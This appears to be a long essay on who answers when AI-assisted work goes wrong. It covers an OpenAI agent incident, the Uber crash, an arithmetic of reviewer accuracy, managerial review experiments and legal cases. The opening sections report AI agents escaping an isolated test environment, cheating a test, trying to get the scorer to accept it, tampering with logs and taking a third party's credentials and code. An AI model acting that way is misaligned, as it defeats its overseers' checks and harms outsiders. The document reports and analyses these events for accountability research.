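OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI did this deliberately, because testers can't measure how much a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Uber also had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, and tests suggest that system could have made a difference too.

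Neither decision was absurd, but each made the trial more dependent on its remaining safeguards. Uber then removed the second operator, and OpenAI relied on an isolated environment that agents had already escaped. Someone responsible for each trial as a whole might have noticed how little protection was left.

#### Who investigated, and what they could ask

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work, which included a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make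 the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

These findings are useful evidence about the agents, but much weaker evidence about the people supervising them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May and the advice in June came earlier, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of them. That account is mainly about technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its procedures for such incidents.

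The NTSB had much more freedom at Tempe. It interviewed Vasquez and her supervisor, compared her statements with her phone records, obtained Uber's disciplinary figures, and tested how far ahead a driver could have seen Herzberg. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for access like the NTSB's, with editorial independence for the investigators. Under Bovens's definition, the forum must be able to question the actor. OpenAI explained itself to outsiders, but it decided which week they would examine.

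The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to routinely log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations, or at least review them. METR also says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many tests ran without one.

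The test's immediate damage was to Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Agents gained access to Hugging Face's production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. An organisation running a trial can accept some risk to its own systems, but not on behalf of a company that doesn't know about the trial.

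### What a named owner could have changed

These cases can't show how often poor accountability leads to harm. We know about them because they went wrong, and we have no count of the trials that went well under similar arrangements. If 90 per cent of all trials lacked clear accountability and this had no effect on whether they failed, there would still be a 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent, chance that three failures picked at random all lacked it. A more useful study would compare failure rates in trials with and without a suitable owner, and allow for how dangerous each trial was.

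The cases are also weak evidence of what happens when nobody is in charge, because Uber had assigned safety to its head of operations and OpenAI had leaders responsible for incidents. The failures concern what these people knew, what other responsibilities they had, and whether anyone had told them when to intervene.

We can still estimate whether an owner with time, information and the power to stop the trial could have prevented each failure.

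| Failure | Would a suitable owner have helped? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uber put one person in each car | Probably | This was a management decision, and Uber later reversed it |
| Nobody checked Vasquez's recordings | Probably | The cameras were already there |
| The software couldn't predict jaywalking | Partly | The limitation was technical, but the hazard was familiar, so Uber could have restricted the tests |
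| OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | Partly | Staff knew of the risk, but measuring it was a technical problem |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o didn't delay its release | Possibly | An owner might also have trusted the good figures |
| Warnings about the agents didn't reach the right leaders | Probably | People inside OpenAI had already seen the behaviour |
| The isolated environment had unknown flaws | No | Naming an owner doesn't reveal a flaw that nobody has found |
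| OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July | Possibly | It depends on whether she would have asked about the message board |

These judgements look firmer in hindsight than they are. The sighting in May stands out because of what happened in July, but a large research company must see odd behaviour from its agents all the time. An owner who halted every test at the first surprise would soon lose her researchers' support. She would do better to decide in advance which events require a halt, such as any unauthorised contact with an outside system. Under that rule, the internet access in May would have led her to stop the training runs involved, even if nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

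An owner would also have had to weigh the drawbacks of putting two people in every car, which are easy to forget after an accident. Uber could have run fewer cars with the same staff and would have learned more slowly. A head of safety might have looked at the new tablet and agreed that one person was enough. But by February 2018 she would also have had a list of 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and would have had to explain why the list didn't change her mind.

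## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Adding a reviewer to an AI tool can make its results worse. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 rent letters and gets 950 of them right. The reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the faulty drafts, which is 30 letters, but she also wrongly changes 4 per cent of the good ones, which is 38. After her review, 58 letters are wrong instead of 50.

| | Good drafts | Faulty drafts |
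|---|---|---|
| Before review | 950 | 50 |
| Drafts the reviewer changes | 38, for the worse | 30, for the better |
| Correct after review | 912 | 30 |

After the review, 942 letters are right, or 94.2 per cent. The association would have done better to post the drafts unread.

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *c* the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of good drafts that she spoils. Accuracy after review is

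*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and this is higher than *a* only if

*w* < *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*.

With the figures above, the limit is 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. In other words, review helps only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are improvements, and in the example only 30 of the 68 are.

The limit gets stricter as the AI system gets better. If the chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time, the same reviewer can spoil no more than 0.6 per cent of the good drafts before she does net harm. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's model may therefore worsen those of this year's, even if she works exactly as before.

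This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a faulty letter does ten times as much harm as spoiling a good one, she can spoil nearly 32 per cent of the good letters and still do more good than harm. The calculation also assumes that she overwrites the draft. If she sends doubtful letters back to the officer instead, a false alarm takes a few minutes but doesn't give any tenant a wrong figure. So the association can make a mediocre reviewer much safer by letting her query amounts but not change them.

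### Why people miss errors

Reviewers miss errors in several ways that call for different remedies, though people often blame a low catch rate on automation bias. A reviewer might miss, for example, that a draft demands £412 from a tenant who owes £214.

- *Automation bias.* The officer opens the rent account, sees £214, and sends the letter anyway because she supposes that the higher figure includes a fee she doesn't know about.
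- *Anchoring.* The draft also describes the tenant as a persistent late payer. The officer reads this before she looks at the payment history, which then seems worse to her than it would have otherwise.
- *Complacency.* The last 200 amounts were right, so she doesn't open the account.

Telling her what the chatbot tends to get wrong may help with the first problem, and hiding the draft until she has looked at the history may help with the second. Neither helps much if an officer has stopped opening the account.

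Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people relied on poor signs of quality, such as ChatGPT's fluent style or the mere presence of citations. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their expertise, as when a seasoned programmer has an agent write in a language she doesn't know well. People usually handle routine decisions by habit and find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. An officer who has approved 60 ordinary letters may therefore review the 61st by habit even if it needs careful analysis.

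A reviewer may also have good reasons to skip the check. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models workers who have no biases but must spend their own effort on checking. In the model, two workers who differ only slightly in how well they can verify an output may behave very differently, and some workers delegate more than their employer would like.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An officer would pay 50p to avoid the effort of checking a letter and £20 to avoid having sent a faulty one. If 5 per cent of drafts are faulty and she can catch 80 per cent of the faults, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.80 × £20, or 80p, to her. She therefore checks every letter, and 1 per cent of those she sends are faulty. For a colleague who can catch only 49 per cent of the faults, a check is worth 49p, which is less than the 50p of effort, so he checks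 none.

Then the supplier halves the chatbot's error rate to 2.5 per cent. A check is now worth only 40p to the careful officer, so she stops checking too. The chatbot's improvement therefore raises the share of her letters that are faulty from 1 to 2.5 per cent. She isn't biased, so training her to avoid bias wouldn't help. Displaying the account balance next to the draft might help, because both officers will check if it takes only 10p worth of effort.

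### Managers and planted errors

Most offices don't know how many errors their reviewers miss, because nobody has a full list of the errors. Researchers can count the misses by planting the errors themselves. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested managers in human resources and finance this way, and also tested whether it matters who they think wrote the document. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

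The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31 per cent said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that their organisation lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. As an illustration, the researchers describe an imaginary accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a human manager must sign off every payment, which protects the company only if the manager reads the memo properly.

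About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, dates the experiment to January 2026 (the draft paper gives January 2025, presumably by mistake). Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field got the same documents with the same errors, but the introductions differed.

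- 261 managers learned that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- 274 learned that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the organisation chart.
- 278 learned that they came from Alex, a human employee who had also reported to them for six months.

Among managers whose organisations don't list AI agents, those who thought they were reviewing a tool's work found only about 42 per cent of the errors, even though they were experienced and review documents in their normal jobs. About 71 per cent of the passages they flagged did contain an error, so by the rule above, acting on all their flags would have improved the documents.

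The flags would probably be less reliable in ordinary work, because every document in the experiment contained errors. With a tenth as many errors and the same number of false alarms, only about one in five of the managers' flags would have been right. Reviewers who do well in a test with many errors can therefore still do harm when errors are rare.

### What the label "AI employee" changed

Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, but it did have an effect among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. The table adds Wiles and colleagues' estimated effects to the results for the tool label. Accuracy is the F1 score, which Gallifant and colleagues also used for their AI system.

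| In organisations with AI on the chart, drafts attributed to | Accuracy (F1) | Asked for a second review when it could cost them money | Responsibility they assigned to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool | 0.44 | 50% | 51% |
| An AI employee | 0.37 | 72% | 42% |
| A human employee | 0.49 | 36% | 57% |

Most of the responsibility that shifted went to the AI system, whose share rose from 19 to about 27 per cent when the managers thought of it as an employee. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to calling a spreadsheet Steve. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but once it has a name they may start to blame Steve.

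The human label serves as a control. Managers in these organisations did slightly better with Alex's work than with the tool's, so they were not simply relaxing whenever somebody else had written the draft. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees neither like tools nor like human workers. Wiles suggested to the New York Times that managers feel answerable for their human staff and their tools, but see an AI employee as the problem of the technical team or of whichever executive wanted it (republished in The Star as *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, 2026).

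#### 16, 17 or 18 per cent

Accounts of the study differ on how much the label reduced error detection. The March 2026 draft gives 16 per cent, the relative fall in F1 from 0.44 to 0.37. HRD gives the same figure for a version published in July. ITmedia's *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news report on a retitled version, gives 17 per cent. According to BCG's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, managers found 18 per cent fewer errors.

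The 18 per cent may measure something else. The March draft's regression results imply that the share of errors found in these organisations fell from about 39 to 32 per cent, a relative fall of 18 per cent. The best short statement is that the label reduced accuracy by about 16 per cent among managers whose organisations list AI agents. The restriction to those organisations matters much more than whether the figure is 16 or 18. BCG's summary leaves it out and mentions only a study of more than 1,200 managers, so a reader would think that the label affects managers in general.

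#### How far to trust the result

If 23 per cent of those who finished the experiment work in organisations with AI on the organisation chart, the result depends on about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The "employee" label changed accuracy by 8.4 points more in these organisations than in the others, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. The evidence is stronger for the increase in second reviews and weaker for managers taking less responsibility themselves, where the difference between the two kinds of organisation is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

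The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't randomise which managers worked in organisations that list AI agents on their charts. Of those organisations, 31 per cent have more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17 per cent of the others, and the managers who answered from them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could account for the pattern, and none did, though something they didn't measure still could. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how managers in such organisations react to the label than about what would happen if another company put AI on its chart.

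The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an established colleague. Alex had also been there for six months, and his work didn't get less scrutiny, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

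#### Passing the document on

When a second review was free, about 98 per cent of the managers in the comparison group asked for one. In the more informative test, managers who asked for a second review were paid if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalised if they had found more. The large increase under the "AI employee" label comes from this test. ITmedia reports that the researchers call it a "hot potato effect", and Wiles told HRD that the managers were "kicking it down the road".

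Most managers had found fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision. In organisations with AI on the organisation chart, about 51 per cent of managers made the decision that the payments rewarded when the AI was labelled a tool, compared with 68 per cent when it was labelled an employee. Managers given the employee label checked less well but were better at asking for a second opinion when they needed one.

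Whether that makes up for the weaker check depends on the second reader. If she is as good as the first and her misses are unrelated to his, the two readers would find about 51 per cent of the errors in drafts from an AI tool and 48 per cent in drafts from an AI employee. The gap shrinks from seven points to about three because managers pass on more of the AI employee's drafts, and the organisation pays for 22 more second reviews per hundred managers. In practice, two colleagues will probably overlook many of the same errors, so the second review will catch fewer errors than this.

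If another AI model does the second review, it may be lenient with AI drafts. The Star describes research from 2025 in which several language models preferred text written by AI to text written by people. The research measured preferences, not error detection, but an organisation should test an AI reviewer for leniency before relying on it.

#### What reviewers know about their own reviewing

Asking staff how carefully they review AI output may not show how carefully they do it. In the survey, 66 per cent of managers from organisations with AI on the chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 per cent of other managers. Yet it was in these organisations that the "employee" label reduced accuracy, and even with the tool label their managers scored slightly lower than managers elsewhere (0.44 against 0.49).

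Reviewers' confidence is no better as a guide to how well they catch errors. Wiles and colleagues found that the label had no clear effect on how confident managers felt about signing off the documents, even where it made them miss more errors. Reviewers who sincerely say they are reading everything carefully may therefore still need testing.

### When AI helps the reviewer

A reviewer can also use AI to check documents that people wrote. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment with a tool for court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded and the plaintiff asks to win by default. Someone must first verify that the paperwork meets requirements such as showing that the defendant agreed to the debt, showing a chain of ownership for it, and being consistent with the original complaint.

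People who used the tool, called the Default Assistant, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people who worked without it. They also took 24 to 34 per cent less time, depending on the requirement, although the savings on two requirements weren't statistically significant. Most of the gain in accuracy came from higher precision, meaning they raised fewer false alarms. There was no sign that they missed more real problems, and on the consistency check they seemed to find more.

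This is evidence that a person and an AI system don't always make a poor team. The arithmetic at the start of the section also favours this combination, since false alarms do the most damage when most of the documents are fine. The tool's suggestions came with citations, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people can take citations as proof of accuracy without opening them. Here the citations probably helped because the task was to compare documents, so a reference to the right page saved a search. An officer checking whether a letter's tone is too harsh can't look up the answer on a cited page.

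The result doesn't show whether people with the tool do better than the tool alone, because the comparison was with people working unaided. A court may have reasons to want a person involved even if the tool does better alone. But an organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers also needs to test the AI system by itself, because reviewers can improve with the tool and still do worse than it would without them.

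### What months of reviewing do to a reviewer

The managers in Wiles's experiment worked for 20 minutes. A reviewer who does the job for a year may get better as she learns which errors to expect, or worse as she gets tired or loses the skills she needs. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of several kinds of decline, some easier to reverse than others.

*Loss of situation awareness* means no longer having a clear picture of what is going on. An officer who returns to a case after an agent has taken twelve steps may not know which balance is current. She still has her skills, and a clear account of the steps could update her in a few minutes. Programmers who supervise coding agents describe a similar problem. They become distant from the code they have to review and struggle to fix even simple faults in it.

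*Skill loss* takes longer to undo. The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite links sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less ability to recognise abnormalities. Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would never learn the skills they needed, and a refresher course can't restore a skill that someone never had.

This evidence is uneven. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between areas of the brain. That may reflect less effort, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would catch in someone else's essay. A more relevant study would test how well people find known errors in unfamiliar documents, let half of them work with AI for six months, and then test everyone again without it. It could also show whether practice without AI restores the skill and how much practice that takes.

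Even a moderate loss could matter. Suppose the reviewer at the start of this section spoiled only 3 per cent of the good drafts, just under the limit of 3.2 per cent, so that her review improved the letters slightly. If after a year she caught 40 per cent of the faults instead of 60, the limit would drop to 2.1 per cent, and accuracy after her review would fall from about 95.2 to 94.2 per cent. Her review would then do more harm than good, although she spoiled no more good drafts than before.

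#### Approval fatigue

People who supervise agents may also stop reading the requests they approve. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for this includes accounts from programmers, one of whom found that the approval process makes "the loop stultifying". These accounts are good evidence that the work is dull, but they can't show how many harmful actions people let through.

The number of approvals doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. An officer's agent might ask for permission 200 times a day, mostly to open files. After a month, she lets it read rent accounts without asking, but still requires it to ask before changing a balance or sending a letter. She now gets five requests a day, so her approvals have fallen by more than 97 per cent, but she probably reads each request more carefully. A colleague who is sick of the interruptions and turns off every request except five trivial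 ones would have the same number of approvals.

To tell the officers apart, the association would need to know which actions each had exempted. It could also count how often they interrupt the agent, but frequent interruptions may mean either that the officer is alert or that the agent keeps making mistakes. The association would learn more by planting a request to change the wrong tenant's balance, provided the test runs on a copy of the accounts.

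Users who enjoy working with an AI system may not notice that their supervision is slipping, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they are reviewing it well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them too readily. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs or actions moved further from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

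### Which conditions help

The evidence that more time helps reviewers catch errors is weaker than common sense suggests. Wiles and colleagues gave every manager the same 20 minutes to review up to five documents, so their experiment can't show how many more errors managers would find in 40. In the court experiment, people were both faster and more accurate. Reviewers need enough time to look up the figures they check, but beyond that minimum, making look-ups quicker may help more than giving reviewers longer to read.

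Asking reviewers for an *independent judgement first* has better support, since anchoring is a well-known bias and reviewers can't anchor on an AI answer they haven't seen. In Gallifant and colleagues' trial with cancer notes, described earlier, reviewers who saw the same suggestions came to agree with each other much more closely, which is consistent with anchoring. But the trial didn't compare seeing the suggestion first with seeing it after making a judgement. Judging everything twice also uses up much of the time the AI system saves. The housing association could ask for independent judgements only on the one or two facts that matter most, such as the amount owed.

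The best argument for *feedback* is that reviewers can't rely on their own impressions. The label made some managers less accurate without clearly changing their confidence, so people evidently need someone else to tell them what they missed. This doesn't show that reviewers improve once they get feedback. Hearing only about missed errors might even make a reviewer worse, because she may start changing more of the good letters. In a batch with few errors, the harm from those changes can easily outweigh the benefit of catching more faults.

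Planted errors are very good for measuring reviewers, but less proven as a way to keep them alert. The test has to be large enough, because a reviewer who finds four planted errors out of ten could have a true catch rate from about 12 to 74 per cent, while 20 out of 50 narrows this to between 26 and 55. The test must also include good letters, or the association won't learn how many she spoils. She would have to leave about 94 good letters unchanged, with no mistakes, before the association could be 95 per cent confident that she stays below the 3.2 per cent limit.

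The *power to stop* an output determines whether noticing an error does any good. None of these experiments tested it. It doesn't help anyone notice an error, but it may affect how hard people look. In the earlier example with the 50p check, having to justify every rejection adds to the cost of checking, so an unbiased officer is more likely to skip it.

Wiles recommends that "every agent is owned by a person" who will be held responsible if it does something wrong. This is reasonable given her results, because accuracy was lowest where managers took the least responsibility. But the experiment didn't include a group with a named owner, so it can't show that naming one would have restored the managers' accuracy. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the experiment and giving half of ALEX-3's supervisors one extra sentence saying that the final document will go out under their own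 name.

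## Who answers when AI-assisted work goes wrong

If a manager signs off a faulty document from ALEX-3, her colleagues may not agree that she should answer for it. The Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective asked people at large US companies about this in their fourth annual study of AI at work. Knowledge at Wharton published the study in October 2026 as the *2026 AI Adoption Report*. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports how more than 1,000 business leaders assigned responsibility for a serious mistake by an AI agent.

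| Who should answer | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Not sure | About 10% |

If the leaders of a single company are this divided, two picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five (3 × 0.25² + 0.10² ≈ 0.20).

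Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because one leader may have pictured a careless prompt and another a faulty vendor update. But when Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often say they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on his remarks to Bloomberg.

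According to the same report, 48 per cent of the managers surveyed let AI do work but require a person to approve it first. Another 35 per cent use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to a person. The remaining 17 per cent let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. So 83 per cent keep a person in the loop. That person is presumably often the employee using the agent, yet only about a quarter of leaders would hold that employee responsible. Many companies evidently rely on approvals without agreeing on what the approver is responsible for.

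### People who expect the blame

UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 IT executives in the United States. Three in four expect IT leaders to be held responsible if an AI agent breaks company policy, exposes data or harms a customer. Almost a quarter would expect to resign or lose their job after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten agree that IT never formally approved most of the agents their organisation uses.

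Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if IT executives feel exposed. The executives were also asked what would happen, whereas Wharton asked what should happen. Still, more than a third of the executives said their organisation would try to handle a serious incident quietly. In that case, no outside forum could question anyone, and the organisation could choose whom to blame without having to explain why.

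Staff may not know where to report a problem with AI. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK, a third did not know whom to contact about one, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

Some executives could do little even if they were told. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders. In 41 per cent of their organisations, agents make or approve material decisions, such as starting payments or signing contracts. This is much higher than Wharton's 17 per cent, perhaps because EY counts any organisation with at least one such use. Only 65 per cent say they can halt an agent at once or revoke its access. In the other organisations, an agent's named owner might be unable to stop it, though that power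 is the main reason for naming her.

Some evidence links clear ownership to better results. In the Wharton study, 58 per cent of organisations with a dedicated chief AI officer reported strong returns, compared with 24 per cent of those that gave the job to an existing executive (Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026)). But companies that already earn a lot from AI are also more likely to create such a post, and returns don't measure errors such as wrong letters sent to customers.

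### Who is the deployer?

Suppose the housing association is in an EU country. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". The exception depends on the activity, not on who pays for the account. It covers the officer when she uses her chatbot to complain to her own landlord, but not when she writes to a tenant about arrears, even on her own phone, because then she is doing her job.

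The letter therefore probably has a deployer, but it could be the officer or the association. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in November 2026, offer some help because they interpret "deployer", though they mainly explain when people must disclose the use of AI. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, explains that a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, but doesn't need technical control. A brand that chooses its advertising agency's AI tools or directs their use is probably a deployer, while a company that merely commissions the agency, without deciding whether or how it uses AI, is not.

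| Situation | Who decided on the use | Likely deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The officer writes to her own landlord | The officer, in her private life | None, because the exception applies |
| The head of housing lets her use her own account for tenants' letters | The association | The association |
| Her manager notices, says nothing and gives her more tenants | The officer at first, then arguably both | Probably the association |
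| The association bans chatbots and she uses one secretly | The officer | Unclear |

The last row is hard because both answers have awkward consequences. If the officer is the deployer, she takes on duties that lawmakers wrote mostly with organisations in mind, and an employer can avoid those duties by not asking what its staff do. If the association is the deployer, it is responsible for a decision it expressly forbade. The advertising example supports treating the officer as the deployer, because the association, like the client, didn't decide to use AI. But an employer can instruct its staff and inspect their work much more closely than a client can with an agency, and the officer wrote the letter on the association's behalf.

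The third row is uncertain too, because nobody can say on which day the manager's silence became a decision. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could also draw these distinctions differently.

For a rent reminder, it matters little who the deployer is. The tool probably isn't high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply, and the duty to label AI-generated text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The tenant can dispute the amount with the association in any case, since the association is demanding the money. The deployer's identity would matter more if a manager secretly used a personal chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

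### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to every provider and deployer, even if a system is low-risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the July 2026 amendment, they only have to support their staff's AI literacy, which Legal 500 calls an obligation of means rather than result. The association could meet this obligation by teaching officers that chatbots state wrong amounts confidently and showing them how to check a draft against the rent account. It wouldn't have to prove that every officer had learned this.

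The association could do this by training everyone, even if it didn't know who uses a chatbot. But if an officer sent a wrong letter, a record of the training would also make it easier to blame her, much as Uber's rule against phones counted against the driver in Tempe. Training gives a reviewer knowledge but no extra time or power, so an association could comply with Article 4 and still allow her only 36 seconds to review each letter.

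### An airline, a consultancy and some lawyers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to answer for its chatbot's incorrect advice. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, which the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

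Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why he should have known to trust one part of the website over another. By the same reasoning, a tenant shouldn't have to check her landlord's letters for errors.

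The decision doesn't bind other courts, but people easily make the argument it rejected without meaning to. A manager in the research by Wiles and colleagues asked of an AI agent called Kevin, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" (SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026)). Unlike the agent, the person at the company who gave it the job can explain that choice, lose money over it or be dismissed for it.

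Deloitte Australia answered for its work without a court ruling. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Its report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The repayment settled the matter between Deloitte and the government, but the public still doesn't know who at Deloitte should have checked the references, or why nobody in the department that commissioned the report did.

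Courts have been stricter with individual lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without reading any of the decisions. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the two lawyers stood by their citations. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He said lawyers may use reliable AI tools but must make sure their filings are accurate. The colleague who signed was essentially a reviewer, and relying on someone else's research did not excuse him.

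In the English case of *Ayinde* (2025), a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council cited five cases that don't exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or invented the citations deliberately. The court also dealt with a solicitor who had filed his client's AI-assisted research without checking it, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings for the barrister partly because she was very junior, and it raised questions about those who had trained and supervised her. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against such misuse, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

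In all of these cases, whoever presented the false statement to an outsider as their own had to answer for it. No provider of a language model paid anything, but nobody had asked the courts to decide whether one should. The lawyers had been trained to look up cases, could do so in a few minutes, and could have refused to file the document. *Mata* and *Ayinde* are therefore a poor basis for blaming the association's temporary worker, who has much less control. The High Court's questions about supervision are a better guide to her situation.

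### When human involvement is meaningful

A UK organisation that uses software for serious decisions has to consider what its reviewers do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on *significant decisions*, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act is stricter if the decision uses sensitive information, such as health data.

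Suppose a housing association's software selects tenants for eviction proceedings, and a worker approves each case in 36 seconds because her manager expects her to. Her name is on every decision, but she can't examine the payment history and has no real choice. A court would probably treat the decisions as solely automated, so the association couldn't take away tenants' rights by having her approve them.

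The Act doesn't specify how long a review should take. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on *profiling*, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as whether they will pay. European data protection authorities gave a more practical test in 2018, in guidance on the older EU rules. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

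The association could also look at what its reviewer has changed so far. Suppose that 3 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong and that she would catch half of those if she examined them properly. She would then reject 1.5 per cent of cases, and the chance that she would reject none of 300 is 0.985^300, about 1 per cent. A record of 300 approvals in a row would be strong evidence that she isn't examining the recommendations properly. If nobody knows how often the software is wrong, the same record is much weaker evidence.

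The Commission's guidelines are more specific, though they concern publishing rather than decisions about individuals. An organisation can leave AI-generated text on matters of public interest unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Jones Walker reports that the review must at least include checking the facts. An editorial policy, an automated review or a "cursory editorial approval" isn't enough, and the organisation loses the exemption if AI substantively changes the text after the sign-off. A similar rule on later changes would suit the rent letters, since a reviewer can hardly answer for a paragraph that the chatbot rewrote after she approved it.

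Both sets of rules free organisations from other duties if a real review takes place, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their reviews. Organisations should therefore have to keep records of what the reviewer saw and changed.

### Should accountability follow control?

Many people who discuss these cases think accountability should follow control. Donna Wilczek of Basware told ITPro that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews an exception answers only for the decision she was really able to make. Basware sells software to businesses, so Wilczek has some interest in how accountability is divided, but the idea is close to Thompson's and to that of Sterz and colleagues.

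Applied to the tenant's letter, the principle divides responsibility roughly like this.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its updates, its warnings | A known defect it didn't disclose |
| Association | Whether to use the tool, on which letters and with what checks | Using it for arrears without an effective check |
| Manager | Caseloads, deadlines and what the team may use | Raising caseloads without asking how officers were coping |
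| User | The facts she types in, the prompt and whether to send the draft | Sending an amount she had time to check |

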